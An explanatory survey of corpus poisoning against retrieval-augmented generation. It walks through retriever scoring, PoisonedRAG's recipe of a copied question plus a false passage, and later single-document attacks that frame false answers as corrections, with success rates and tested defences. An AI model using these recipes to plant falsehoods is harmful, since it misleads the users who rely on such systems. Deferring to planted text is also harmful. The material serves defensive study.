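# Dormant poisoning of retrieval corpora: documents planted to surface only for chosen queries

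## What does it mean for a planted document to lie dormant?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, for text relevant to a user's query and gives that text to a language model, which uses it to answer. The corpus may be Wikipedia, a company's internal files, a mailbox or the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge is limited to its training data and models sometimes make things up. But anyone who can add a document to the corpus can get text to the model, which creates a security problem. In dormant poisoning, an attacker plants a document that the search returns for one question, word or topic and for almost nothing else, so the people who run the system have few chances to notice it.

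### From a question to an answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng and colleagues, uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" A program called the retriever scores every document in the corpus by how well it matches the question and keeps the k best, where k is a small number such as ten. The system then pastes these top-k documents into the model's prompt, along with the question and a standing instruction to answer from them. The model can read the right name from an accurate company profile if one is among them, but if they include a planted document that names Tim Cook, it may answer "Tim Cook", the false answer that Zou and colleagues picked for this question.

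The retriever passes only the k highest-scoring documents to the model. If k is ten, a planted document ranked eleventh has no effect on the answer, however persuasive it is. So a document is dormant for a given query when at least k others outscore it, which depends on how the retriever computes the scores.

### Scoring by shared words

A lexical retriever scores documents by the words they share with the query. The standard formula is BM25. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives it in the form that the open-source search library Lucene uses:

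score(q, d) = sum over the query's words t of IDF(t) × f(t, d) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

IDF stands for inverse document frequency and measures how rare a word is. N is the number of documents in the corpus and n(t) is the number that contain the word t, so a word found in most documents adds almost nothing to the score. In the fraction on the right of the first line, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d. The fraction grows with each repeat but never reaches 1, so no word can add more than its IDF to the score. The term |d| / avgdl compares the document's length with the average and lowers the scores of long documents, which would otherwise benefit just from containing more words. The constant k₁ (unrelated to the k in top-k) sets how quickly the gain from each repeat shrinks, and b sets how much length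 matters. In *The Fusion Tax*, a study of combined search methods, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) ran BM25 with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults of the research toolkit Anserini. The example below uses the same values.

Suppose an office corpus holds three notes and somebody searches for "visitor parking".

| Note | "visitor" adds | "parking" adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Visitor parking is free on Sundays | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
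| B. Staff parking costs ten euros a month and parking permits expire yearly | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C. The canteen opens at noon daily | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Visitor" occurs in one of the three notes, so its IDF is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98. "Parking" occurs in two, so its IDF is ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.47. Note A has six words against an average of eight, so its length term is 0.6 + 0.4 × 6/8 = 0.9, and a single occurrence of a word scores 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.55 of that word's IDF. Note B contains "parking" twice but has twelve words, so it scores 2 / (2 + 0.9 × 1.2) = 0.65 of that word's IDF. Note A ranks first by a comfortable margin.

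For the query "canteen hours", note C scores 0.54. Notes A and B score exactly zero because they share no word with the query, not because anyone designed them to stay hidden. Rare words affect scores much more in a large corpus than in this toy one. Among a million documents, a word that occurs in only one has an IDF of 13.4, while a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of 0.69.

### Scoring by meaning, and by both

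A dense retriever compares vectors instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Zou and colleagues write the score as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q encodes the question, f_T encodes the document, and Sim is usually the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their direction counts. A note reading "guests may leave their cars behind the north building" shares no word with "visitor parking", but a good encoder should give the two similar vectors.

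Dense retrievers cope with paraphrase but can miss rare terms and identifiers, as Chauhan and Agarwal note, whereas a single typo can distort a lexical score. BM25 scores a document zero if it shares no terms with the query, but under dense retrieval every document has some similarity to every query. A planted document therefore stays dormant under dense retrieval only because other documents are closer to the query.

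Hybrid retrieval combines the two. One common way is a weighted sum:

hybrid score = α × dense score + (1 − α) × lexical score

BM25 scores and cosine similarities use different scales, so the system first rescales each set to between 0 and 1. It subtracts the lowest score among the candidates and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest. The three notes' BM25 scores of 0.80, 0.31 and 0 become 1, 0.38 and 0. The weight α has to be tuned. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) found that 0.8 worked well on three datasets of the kind their encoder had trained on.

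The other way, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

fused score = 1 / (60 + lexical rank) + 1 / (60 + dense rank)

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, chose the constant 60 in a pilot experiment, where it was close to the best value and the exact choice made little difference. Under this formula, a document ranked first in one list and hundredth in the other scores 0.0226, while a document ranked twentieth in both scores 0.0250. A planted document that ranks high in only one list can therefore fall below documents that rank moderately well in both.

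The formula applied to a planted document depends on the product. Chauhan and Agarwal reviewed vendors' documentation in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and a widely used component of the LangChain framework either recommend rank fusion or offer only that. OpenSearch and Weaviate combine rescaled scores by default.

### Poisoning the corpus and poisoning the training data

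Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a retrieval corpus to change what the system retrieves or answers. In training data poisoning, an older attack, the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. This changes the model's weights, and deleting the bad examples afterwards does not undo the damage. Corpus poisoning leaves the weights unchanged. It takes effect when the search system indexes the document and stops when somebody removes the document, except for any answers already given or stored. It is also possible for people who have no access to a model's training. Zou and colleagues point out that compromising a model or retriever is hard when the developer takes it ready-made from a company like Meta or Google.

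A backdoor usually means behaviour that training has put into a model's weights and that appears only when a trigger is present. In their survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) extend the word to planted documents that a retriever returns only for queries containing a trigger, and call these "test-time" backdoor attacks as opposed to "training-time" ones. The two can look alike from the outside, but the condition for retrieving a planted document comes from its text and an unaltered scoring rule, and a defender who finds the document can read it.

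### Dormancy as a pair of rates

Almost every document is dormant for almost every query. If each query returns k documents out of N, the average document surfaces for k/N of queries. With ten results per query and 100,000 documents, that is 0.01%.

Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured the spread around that average in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. They ran 5,571 test queries against 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science, with k set to ten. Of the queries, 500 were computed topic centres and the rest were real questions. About 99% of ordinary documents would surface for at most 0.07% of the queries, or about four. Natural hubs, the 1% of documents that surfaced most often without tampering, had a median of only 0.11%, or about six queries. The queries had 55,710 places to fill in total, so at least 44,000 of the documents surfaced for none of them.

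*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the same skew in terms of hubs and "anti-hubs", the documents that searches seldom return. It puts the normal rate much higher, at 2 to 5%. That cannot be typical of a large corpus, because with ten results per query, an average of 2% implies a corpus of 500 documents. A rate of appearance is hard to interpret without knowing the number of results per query (k) and the number of documents in the corpus (N).

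Search researchers have long had a measure for this. The retrievability of a document, as *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) defines it, is the number of queries in a given set for which the document makes the top ranks. For a poisoned document one total is not enough, because the attacker wants it high for some queries and low for the rest. So the count has to be split in two:

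- The on-target retrieval rate is the share of target queries, those for which the attacker wants the document to surface, that bring a poisoned document into the top-k.
- The off-target retrieval rate is the share of all other queries that do so. The lower it is, the more dormant the document.

Judging whether a planted document is dormant requires both its on-target and off-target rates. A page of random letters may have an off-target rate of zero, but it is harmless because its on-target rate is also zero. A document that surfaces for every query has a perfect on-target rate but is not dormant.

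Published work more often reports the on-target rate, under various names. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, call it "appeared@k". Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, call it target exposure, and also count how often a query returns any poisoned document, including one meant for a different query. The two rates can differ widely. In one test they planted five documents for each of 323 queries in NFCorpus, a small medical collection, until almost a third of the corpus was poison. With an older kind of vector search, 80.5% of queries returned a document planted for them, but 96.6% returned some planted document, and the top ten results held 7.2 planted documents on average. Only five could have been meant for the query, so on average at least 2.2 of the ten were planted for other queries.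 An attacker trying to avoid notice would use far less poison, but the test shows that documents aimed at one query can also surface for others.

Even if a document surfaces for none of 5,571 randomly drawn queries, its true off-target rate could still be as high as about 0.05% (at 95% confidence). On a service that handles a million queries a day, that is about 500 unplanned appearances daily.

The attacker needs the planted document to be retrieved and then to influence the model's answer. The attack success rate is the share of target queries for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. It is usually lower than the on-target retrieval rate, since the model may receive a planted text and still answer correctly from the others. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the document wasn't in the top-k or that it was retrieved but didn't produce the output the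 attacker wanted.

### What an attacker can aim at

The set of target queries can be as narrow as one sentence or as wide as everything anyone might ask.

| Condition | Example | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One exact question | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" | The wording, or something close to it |
| A topic | Any query about Harry Potter | A sample of likely queries |
| A trigger word | Any query that contains a certain brand name | The word |
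| All queries | Anything at all | A broad sample of queries |

Ben-Tov and Sharif sort attackers in much the same way, into those who know all the target queries, those who know only the topic, and those who know almost nothing. They regard the second case as the realistic one. Somebody spreading a falsehood about a public figure wants to reach people who ask about that figure, but cannot know how they will phrase their questions. Universal poisoning is at the far end of this range and is the opposite of dormant poisoning. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced the term "corpus poisoning" for a universal attack.

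The wider the condition, the harder it is to say which queries are off-target. Even if the condition is one exact question, a paraphrase could count as on-target or off-target. If it is a topic, the answer depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. A document about Harry Potter will seem completely dormant if the other test queries concern tax law, and perhaps less so if they concern other fantasy novels. A low off-target rate is easy to achieve when it is measured only on remote subjects.

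### Who can add documents, and what they know

Attackers can add documents to many corpora without breaking in. Zou and colleagues list possible attackers, including people who edit Wikipedia, people who publish fake news or run malicious websites that a system later collects, and insiders with access to a company's knowledge base. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif also list Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records as possible routes. If an assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who can send an email to it can add to the corpus. Shared files work the same way. Habler and colleagues recount how the firm Noma Security used one shared Google Doc to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents.

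Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot change the user's query, other people's documents or the retriever. Zou and colleagues, and Ben-Tov and Sharif, also assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus, so the planted documents have to outrank documents the attacker cannot see.

Attackers differ in their access to the retriever. A white-box attacker has its internals, above all the encoder's weights, and can compute exactly how a change of wording moves a document's vector, while a black-box attacker lacks these internals. Definitions vary between papers. For Zou and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, and a white-box attacker knows the retriever but has no access to the language model. Tran and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who can submit texts to an encoder and get the vectors back.

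White-box access is often a realistic assumption, because many systems run on encoders that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one popular model by February 2025, and seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open. With BM25, white-box and black-box access are nearly the same, since the formula is public and only the corpus statistics, such as how rare each word is, remain hidden.

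How much of the query the attacker knows also matters, and Sung and colleagues varied it. They planted five documents per query in SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, and searched it with a hybrid of BM25 and the older vector method. On 162 long queries, documents that contained two randomly chosen words of the query reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, about 40% of the query words that counted, they did so 89.5% of the time. The attacker in that test did not need to know the full query or which words were rare in the corpus.

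## How does poisoning aimed at one question work?

PoisonedRAG, first posted by Zou and colleagues in February 2024, has become the standard attack that later work on RAG poisoning builds on or defends against. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes a few short texts that support the false answer. In the simplest version, each text begins with the question itself.

### What the attacker is trying to maximise

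The attacker chooses M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each, and may add N texts per question. Let D be the existing corpus, Γ the set of all planted texts, and E(Q, D ∪ Γ) the k texts that the retriever returns for question Q from the two combined. Zou and colleagues then state the attacker's problem as choosing Γ to maximise

(1/M) × sum over i = 1 … M of 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

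The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the false answer to question i and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate. It includes only the target questions, so preventing the texts from being retrieved for other questions does not increase it.

Nobody in the attacker's position can solve this directly. The attacker cannot read D or query the model that will answer. Even with the model's weights, it would be expensive to compute how each word of a planted text affects the answer, and a text tuned to one model might not work on another. So Zou and colleagues replace the problem with two conditions on each planted text:

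- The retrieval condition: the text is in the top-k for the target question.
- The generation condition: the model gives the false answer when the text is the only document it receives.

The generation condition is based on the idea that a text which misleads the model by itself will probably also mislead it alongside other texts. The paper calls both conditions necessary, which is right for retrieval but slightly too strong for generation. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) wrote texts meant to produce a false answer only when combined with a genuine document. Of 311 attempts against Llama-3-8B, 27 produced the false answer, and only 7 of those needed both documents. Texts that break the generation condition can therefore work, but far less reliably.

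### Why the question can serve as bait

The two conditions can conflict. A document containing only the question is very easy to retrieve, but it doesn't give an answer. A convincing false story may mislead the model but rank below genuine documents. Zou and colleagues avoid this conflict by building each text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. S gets the document retrieved, and I contains the false answer.

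They write I first, by giving GPT-4 the question and the false answer and asking for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. In the OpenAI example, GPT-4 produced a short news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. They then test the generation condition by giving a model the passage and the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, they generate another passage, up to 50 times. On average, each text took between 1.2 and 2.7 tries, depending on the dataset.

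The black-box attacker uses the target question as S. This attacker cannot compute similarity scores, but any reasonable retriever should give a high score to a text that repeats the query. If the retriever uses one encoder for both questions and documents and compares them by cosine similarity, a text identical to the query gets the maximum score of 1. Adding I moves the document's vector away from the question's, but probably not far, because I is about the same subject. Because S is a question, it makes no claim that could contradict the false answer. Zou and colleagues suggest that it may also help the model connect the passage to what the user asked.

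A white-box attacker can do better on retrieval by choosing

S = the S′ that maximises Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

The search starts from the question and swaps words, using the encoder's gradients to find changes that would raise the similarity. It takes about 26 seconds per text and tends to turn the question into a jumble of words. The black-box version needs no search.

### The experiment

Zou and colleagues used three question-answering datasets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from web pages. From each dataset they drew 100 closed questions, which have specific factual answers, in ten batches of ten. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it was wrong.

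They planted five texts per question and retrieved the top five. The default retriever was Contriever, a dense retriever, with dot-product similarity. They tested eight language models: PaLM 2 (the default), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna. All are old by the standards of late 2026, and the next section covers how newer models fare.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
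|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without attack, PaLM 2 | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Target false answer without attack, PaLM 2 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Attack success, black-box, PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Attack success, black-box, range over eight models | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| Attack success, white-box, PaLM 2 | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The figures for how often the model gave the target false answer without an attack come from the first version of Zou and colleagues' paper. They matter because the attack would look stronger than it is if the model often gave that answer anyway.

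White-box access brought little benefit. It raised the share of planted texts in the top five results from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS-MARCO, but the success rate with PaLM 2 stayed the same or fell slightly. Zou and colleagues suspect that word swaps slightly damage the text's meaning, and that the white-box version loses whatever help the plain question gave the model.

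A larger corpus gave little protection. With the texts planted among 21,015,324 passages from a full copy of English Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded for 95%, 100% and 94% of the questions from the three datasets. An extra passage could push a planted text out of the top five only by scoring higher for that question, and few did. More elaborate RAG systems resisted the attack somewhat better. Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to retrieve and critiques its own drafts, gave the false answer for 77% of the Natural Questions targets. CRAG, which grades the retrieved texts before using them, did so for 78%. An agent that could search several times before answering did so for 72%, and for only 52% of the MS-MARCO targets.

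### How to count a success

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if a string match finds the false answer anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply rejects that answer. In one case counted as a success, the planted text said that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated this, then correctly said that the real composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber.

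The researchers also checked the replies by hand. By their count, the black-box attack on Natural Questions succeeded 98% of the time against PaLM 2 and 92% against GPT-4, compared with 97% for both under the original scoring method. That method therefore inflated the results only slightly overall.

How success is measured can matter much more in other set-ups. Dahal and Xiong repeated the attack with Llama-3-8B. With five planted texts, string matching gave success rates of 92% on Natural Questions and 96% on HotpotQA, close to the original figures. With one planted text on HotpotQA, it gave 60%. But when another model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, only 35% clearly did, and 9% were uncertain. String matching also found the target answer in 17% of HotpotQA replies when no text was planted. One likely reason is that some HotpotQA questions ask which of two people or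 things fits a description, so a correct reply may mention both.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also used a model as judge and got lower success rates for the black-box attack: 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Their retrieval scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA matched the original scores, at 0.96 and 1.00. The planted texts reached the model just as often, so the difference must come from how the model used them or how the judge scored the replies. It seems safest to treat 97% as the result for one set-up, and 60% to 97% as the range for five planted texts on Natural Questions.

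### Which part does the work?

Zou and colleagues compare PoisonedRAG with several simpler or older attacks, again with five planted texts per question. Two of these attacks each use only one of PoisonedRAG's two parts, which shows what each part contributes. Each cell below gives the share of the top five places that the planted texts filled, then the attack success rate.

| What each planted text contains | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
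|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone (S) | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| The false passage alone (I) | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% | 75%, 71% |
| Random characters optimised for retrieval | 99%, 1% | 100%, 1% | 97%, 3% |

Planted text consisting only of the question filled every place in the retrieved results but almost never produced the false answer, because it contained no information the model could use. The random characters from the universal attack mentioned earlier were also retrieved and failed for the same reason.

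On Natural Questions, the false passage alone filled just under half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Adding the question doubled the share of places and raised success to 97%. The pattern was the same on MS-MARCO. But on HotpotQA, the false passage alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time, probably because HotpotQA questions are long and specific. One asks which of two named writers came from England, and any passage that answers it will naturally name both. A short query like "Shanghai gmt time difference" gives the passage much less to match.

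The HotpotQA result is more worrying for a defender. A filter might look for a question pasted at the front of a document, which looks a little odd, but a false passage without one is just a short, incorrect text about the subject.

The instruction in the fourth row is a form of prompt injection, in which a document contains commands for the model. It also includes the target question, which is why the retriever often returned it. The instruction did worse than the false passage with the question in front on all three datasets, so an attacker targeting these models could use a false statement of fact instead of a command.

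### Five texts for five places

The five planted texts usually filled all of the top five places. On Natural Questions they filled an average of 4.8 of the five places (96%), so at least about 80 of the 100 questions must have had no genuine text. On HotpotQA practically every question had none. In these cases the model, which was always instructed to answer from the texts it received, had no genuine text to compare with the false ones.

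The headline success rate therefore mostly measures what happens when the attacker supplies all the evidence, and is only a weak indication of whether a model prefers false evidence to true. A model could resist such an attack only by relying on its own memory over the documents, which would defeat much of the purpose of RAG.

Zou and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they fixed the number of planted texts among the five. These are the success rates for the black-box attack:

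| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With one false text among four genuine ones, the model still gave the attacker's answer about half the time. That is a high rate, but "genuine" means only that the attacker did not write the text, so some of the four may have been about something else or lacked the answer. Even without an attack, the model got 30% of the target questions from Natural Questions wrong.

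*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes an attack with a single document, argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The table doesn't show how many of the other texts contained the correct answer, so we can't use it to check this claim. But an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the balance between planted and correct texts strongly affects the attack's success. When they added more texts with the correct answer to the Natural Questions corpus, the success rate of the same attack fell from 62% to 11%. On HotpotQA, it fell from 81% to 20%. The retrieval score roughly halved on both, so planted texts still reached the model fairly often, but now alongside more texts with the correct answer.

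This suggests that the attack is most dangerous for questions the corpus barely covers. A company's internal files, for example, may contain one page about a given procedure, or none. Facts that many documents repeat are harder to overturn, at least with five planted texts.

### More texts, or more places

The same arithmetic explains the effect of N, the number of planted texts per question. Zou and colleagues found that with k at five, success rose until N reached five and then levelled off, because only five texts could be retrieved. When they held N at five and raised k instead, success stayed high until k passed five and then declined. Nearly all the planted texts were still in the top-k, but genuine texts filled the added places.

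Retrieving more texts per query is therefore a possible defence, and the researchers tested it by retrieving 50. On HotpotQA, the five planted texts then made up about a tenth of what the model received, and the black-box attack still succeeded 41% of the time, down from 99%. This defence also requires the model to process ten times as much text for every query. The attacker can respond by planting more texts, which raised the success rate again in the researchers' tests.

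Most other settings made little difference. The attack worked about as well with longer or shorter false passages, and with the question after the passage instead of before it. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 97% of the time with Contriever, 96% with a version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO, and 95% with ANCE, another dense retriever. The paper didn't test a lexical retriever such as BM25, but a document that contains the whole question has an advantage there too. Weaker models could also write the false passages, given two examples to imitate. With passages by LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on Natural Questions and 79% on MS-MARCO.

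The remaining failures had two main causes. Sometimes a genuine text ranked in the top five and the model based its answer on it. In other cases, the false passage included the correct answer. One passage was meant to make GPT-3.5 call the CH₃COO⁻ ion sulfate, but it mentioned that the usual name is acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

### Three more defences

Besides retrieving more texts, Zou and colleagues tested three defences that others had developed for different attacks.

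The most direct defence against a planted copy of the question was to reword the question before the search. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, so the planted copy no longer matched exactly. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The defence helped only a little because dense retrievers are built to match paraphrases. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the user's exact words, and in practice poisoning aimed at one question also covers its close rewordings.

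Perplexity filtering looks for unnatural text by measuring how improbable a passage is under a language model. Garbled text usually scores high. Here any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. That is unsurprising for the black-box texts, which consist of an ordinary question followed by fluent prose from GPT-4. The white-box texts were only slightly easier to detect. The scores themselves are in some doubt, because the paper says they came from OpenAI's cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer. It splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

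The last defence, removing duplicates, had no effect. It compared SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a single character changes, so it could catch only exact copies, and GPT-4 had written a different passage each time. This is a weak test of duplicate removal in general, because all five black-box texts for a question begin with the same sentence. A search for partial overlap might have found them, though it might also have flagged ordinary FAQ pages.

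### Dormant without being designed for it

PoisonedRAG's texts are dormant because each one is about a single question, and other documents outrank it for almost any other question. A universal attack has to outrank those documents too, by searching for a text whose vector is close to the vectors of many unrelated queries.

Zou and colleagues briefly measured how often planted texts were retrieved for questions they didn't target. They used 1,000 such questions from Natural Questions, 100 in each of ten trials, and checked whether any planted text appeared in the top five results. This happened for three questions (0.3%) in the black-box setting and nine (0.9%) in the white-box setting. The planted texts affected the model's answers to none of the questions in the black-box setting and four in the white-box setting. With numbers this small, the difference between three and nine could easily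 be chance.

A rate of 0.3% is low, but higher than that of ordinary documents. If each trial used the standard ten target questions, the corpus held 50 planted texts at a time. Fifty average documents in a corpus of 2.7 million would appear in the top five for about 0.01% of questions. The planted texts appeared about 30 times as often, although with only three cases the true ratio could be from about 7 to 90. A likely explanation is that every planted text is written to answer the sort of question people ask, unlike most Wikipedia passages.

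An example in the paper's appendix shows how a planted text can surface for a question it wasn't aimed at. When asked how many seasons *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* has, the retriever returns a text planted for a question about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars*. Both questions ask for a number and concern *Star Wars*. Most of the 1,000 test questions would have had nothing in common with any of the targets, so the 0.3% is a poor measure of how often a planted text surfaces for questions similar to its target.

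## Does it still work with one document, rerankers and newer models?

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues gave the attacker three advantages: five planted texts for five search results, a search with a single ranking step, and language models from 2022 and 2023. When later studies removed these advantages, success rates usually fell, sometimes almost to zero, but attacks designed for the new conditions recovered much of the loss.

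### One document per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single text per question. Like PoisonedRAG's texts, it begins with the question so that the retriever finds it. It then mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the false answer as the current one. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to get by asking the system. One version of the attack fills in a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose.

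Two studies from autumn 2026 develop the same idea. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants a story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and a list of authorities endorses the new one. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants a text that says the old answer was right according to the records of the time, then reports a correction. All three studies used 100 questions from each of the three datasets in the PoisonedRAG experiment, retrieved five texts per question, and ran earlier attacks with one text each for comparison. The table gives the range of success rates across all datasets and models.

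| Attack, with one planted text | CorruptRAG's own study | Lu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–83% | 22–46% | 10–47% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85–97% | 55–77% | 41–78% |
| ToxicRAG | – | 61–91% | – |
| Logic hijacking | – | – | 24–82% |

CorruptRAG did much worse when other researchers tested it than in its own study, and each new attack looks best in the paper that proposes it. Differences between the models tested may explain part of this. CorruptRAG's study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all at least two years old. Lu and colleagues used four small open models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B, Phi-4 and Gemma 4 12B, and only Gemma 4 is from 2026.

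The ToxicRAG figures need the most caution because Lu and colleagues searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, they indexed just 115 to 127 genuine passages, about one per question, and added 100 planted documents, which made up almost half of the corpus. Planted documents filled 47% of the top five places, although only one of the five could have been written for the question. The model therefore received very little genuine evidence against the false story. Lu and colleagues state that their results don't describe retrieval over a full corpus.

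Zhao and colleagues did search the full collections. With Llama 3.1 8B, their attack succeeded for 82% of the questions from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS-MARCO. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model found that the reply endorsed the false answer, and a manual check of 150 verdicts found 98% of them correct. On questions that Llama answered correctly without the attack, the success rates were 79%, 78% and 38%. None of the planted documents surfaced for 100 unrelated queries, though a test of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

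Their attacker first asks the system six questions to learn which sources it relies on. It isn't clear that this helps. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the questions and 73% without them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). On MS-MARCO, there was no gain.

### How much opposition did the planted document face?

In these tests, the single planted document often competed with fewer than four texts that supported the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examined a sample of 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three such texts among the top five.

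Researchers can create stronger opposition by adding correct texts to the corpus. When the CorruptRAG study did this on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success with one text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from about 96% to about 80%. The test by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, part of their RAG Security Bench, was harsher. It covered CorruptRAG as well as PoisonedRAG, with either 5 or 30 correct texts added per question:

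| Attack and dataset | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG (template), Natural Questions | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The attacker did worse here despite planting more texts (five per question, judging by the retrieval scores). Each added correct text began with a copy of the target question, which is also how the attacker gets planted texts retrieved, so the correct texts pushed the planted ones out of the results. With five added texts, the retrieval score of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 0.86 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it seldom reached the model. A defender can use this method only for questions known in advance, and a corpus that simply covers a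 subject well would probably give less protection than the table suggests.

### Why an update can outweigh a majority

Suppose four pages name one person as a company's director and a fifth names someone else. If the fifth page only states the new name, either it or the other four must be wrong, and a reader will usually believe the four. If it says that the director changed in March, the other four may simply be older, so they no longer count as evidence against it.

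Trusting a lone document that reports a change is often correct. When a fact changes, the first page to report it is outnumbered by older pages, so a model that always sided with the majority would get recent events wrong. A defender therefore can't just teach the model to distrust any document that contradicts the rest, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether an update is real. For facts that cannot change, such as who acted in an old film, the planted document has to claim that somebody corrected the record.

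Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the story matter by writing six versions of each planted document for Natural Questions, again with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Treatment of the old answer | No explanation for the change | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 55% | 60% |
| Denies it | 64% | 73% |
| Concedes it, then updates it | 65% | 82% |

Mentioning the old answer and explaining the change both helped. The full version beat the one that left out the old answer on 24 questions and lost on 2. Zhao and colleagues emphasize conceding the old answer instead of denying it, but the evidence for that is weaker. Conceding and denying worked equally well without an explanation, and the nine-point gap between them with an explanation could be due to chance. Even the bare assertion succeeded for more than half of the questions.

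### Spreading the claim over several documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) instead divided a false claim among five documents that each look harmless. By default, only about a fifth of each paragraph hints at the false answer, and the rest is ordinary text on the subject. They tested 108 combinations of dataset, retriever, number of results, database set-up and answering model. The answering models were Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025.

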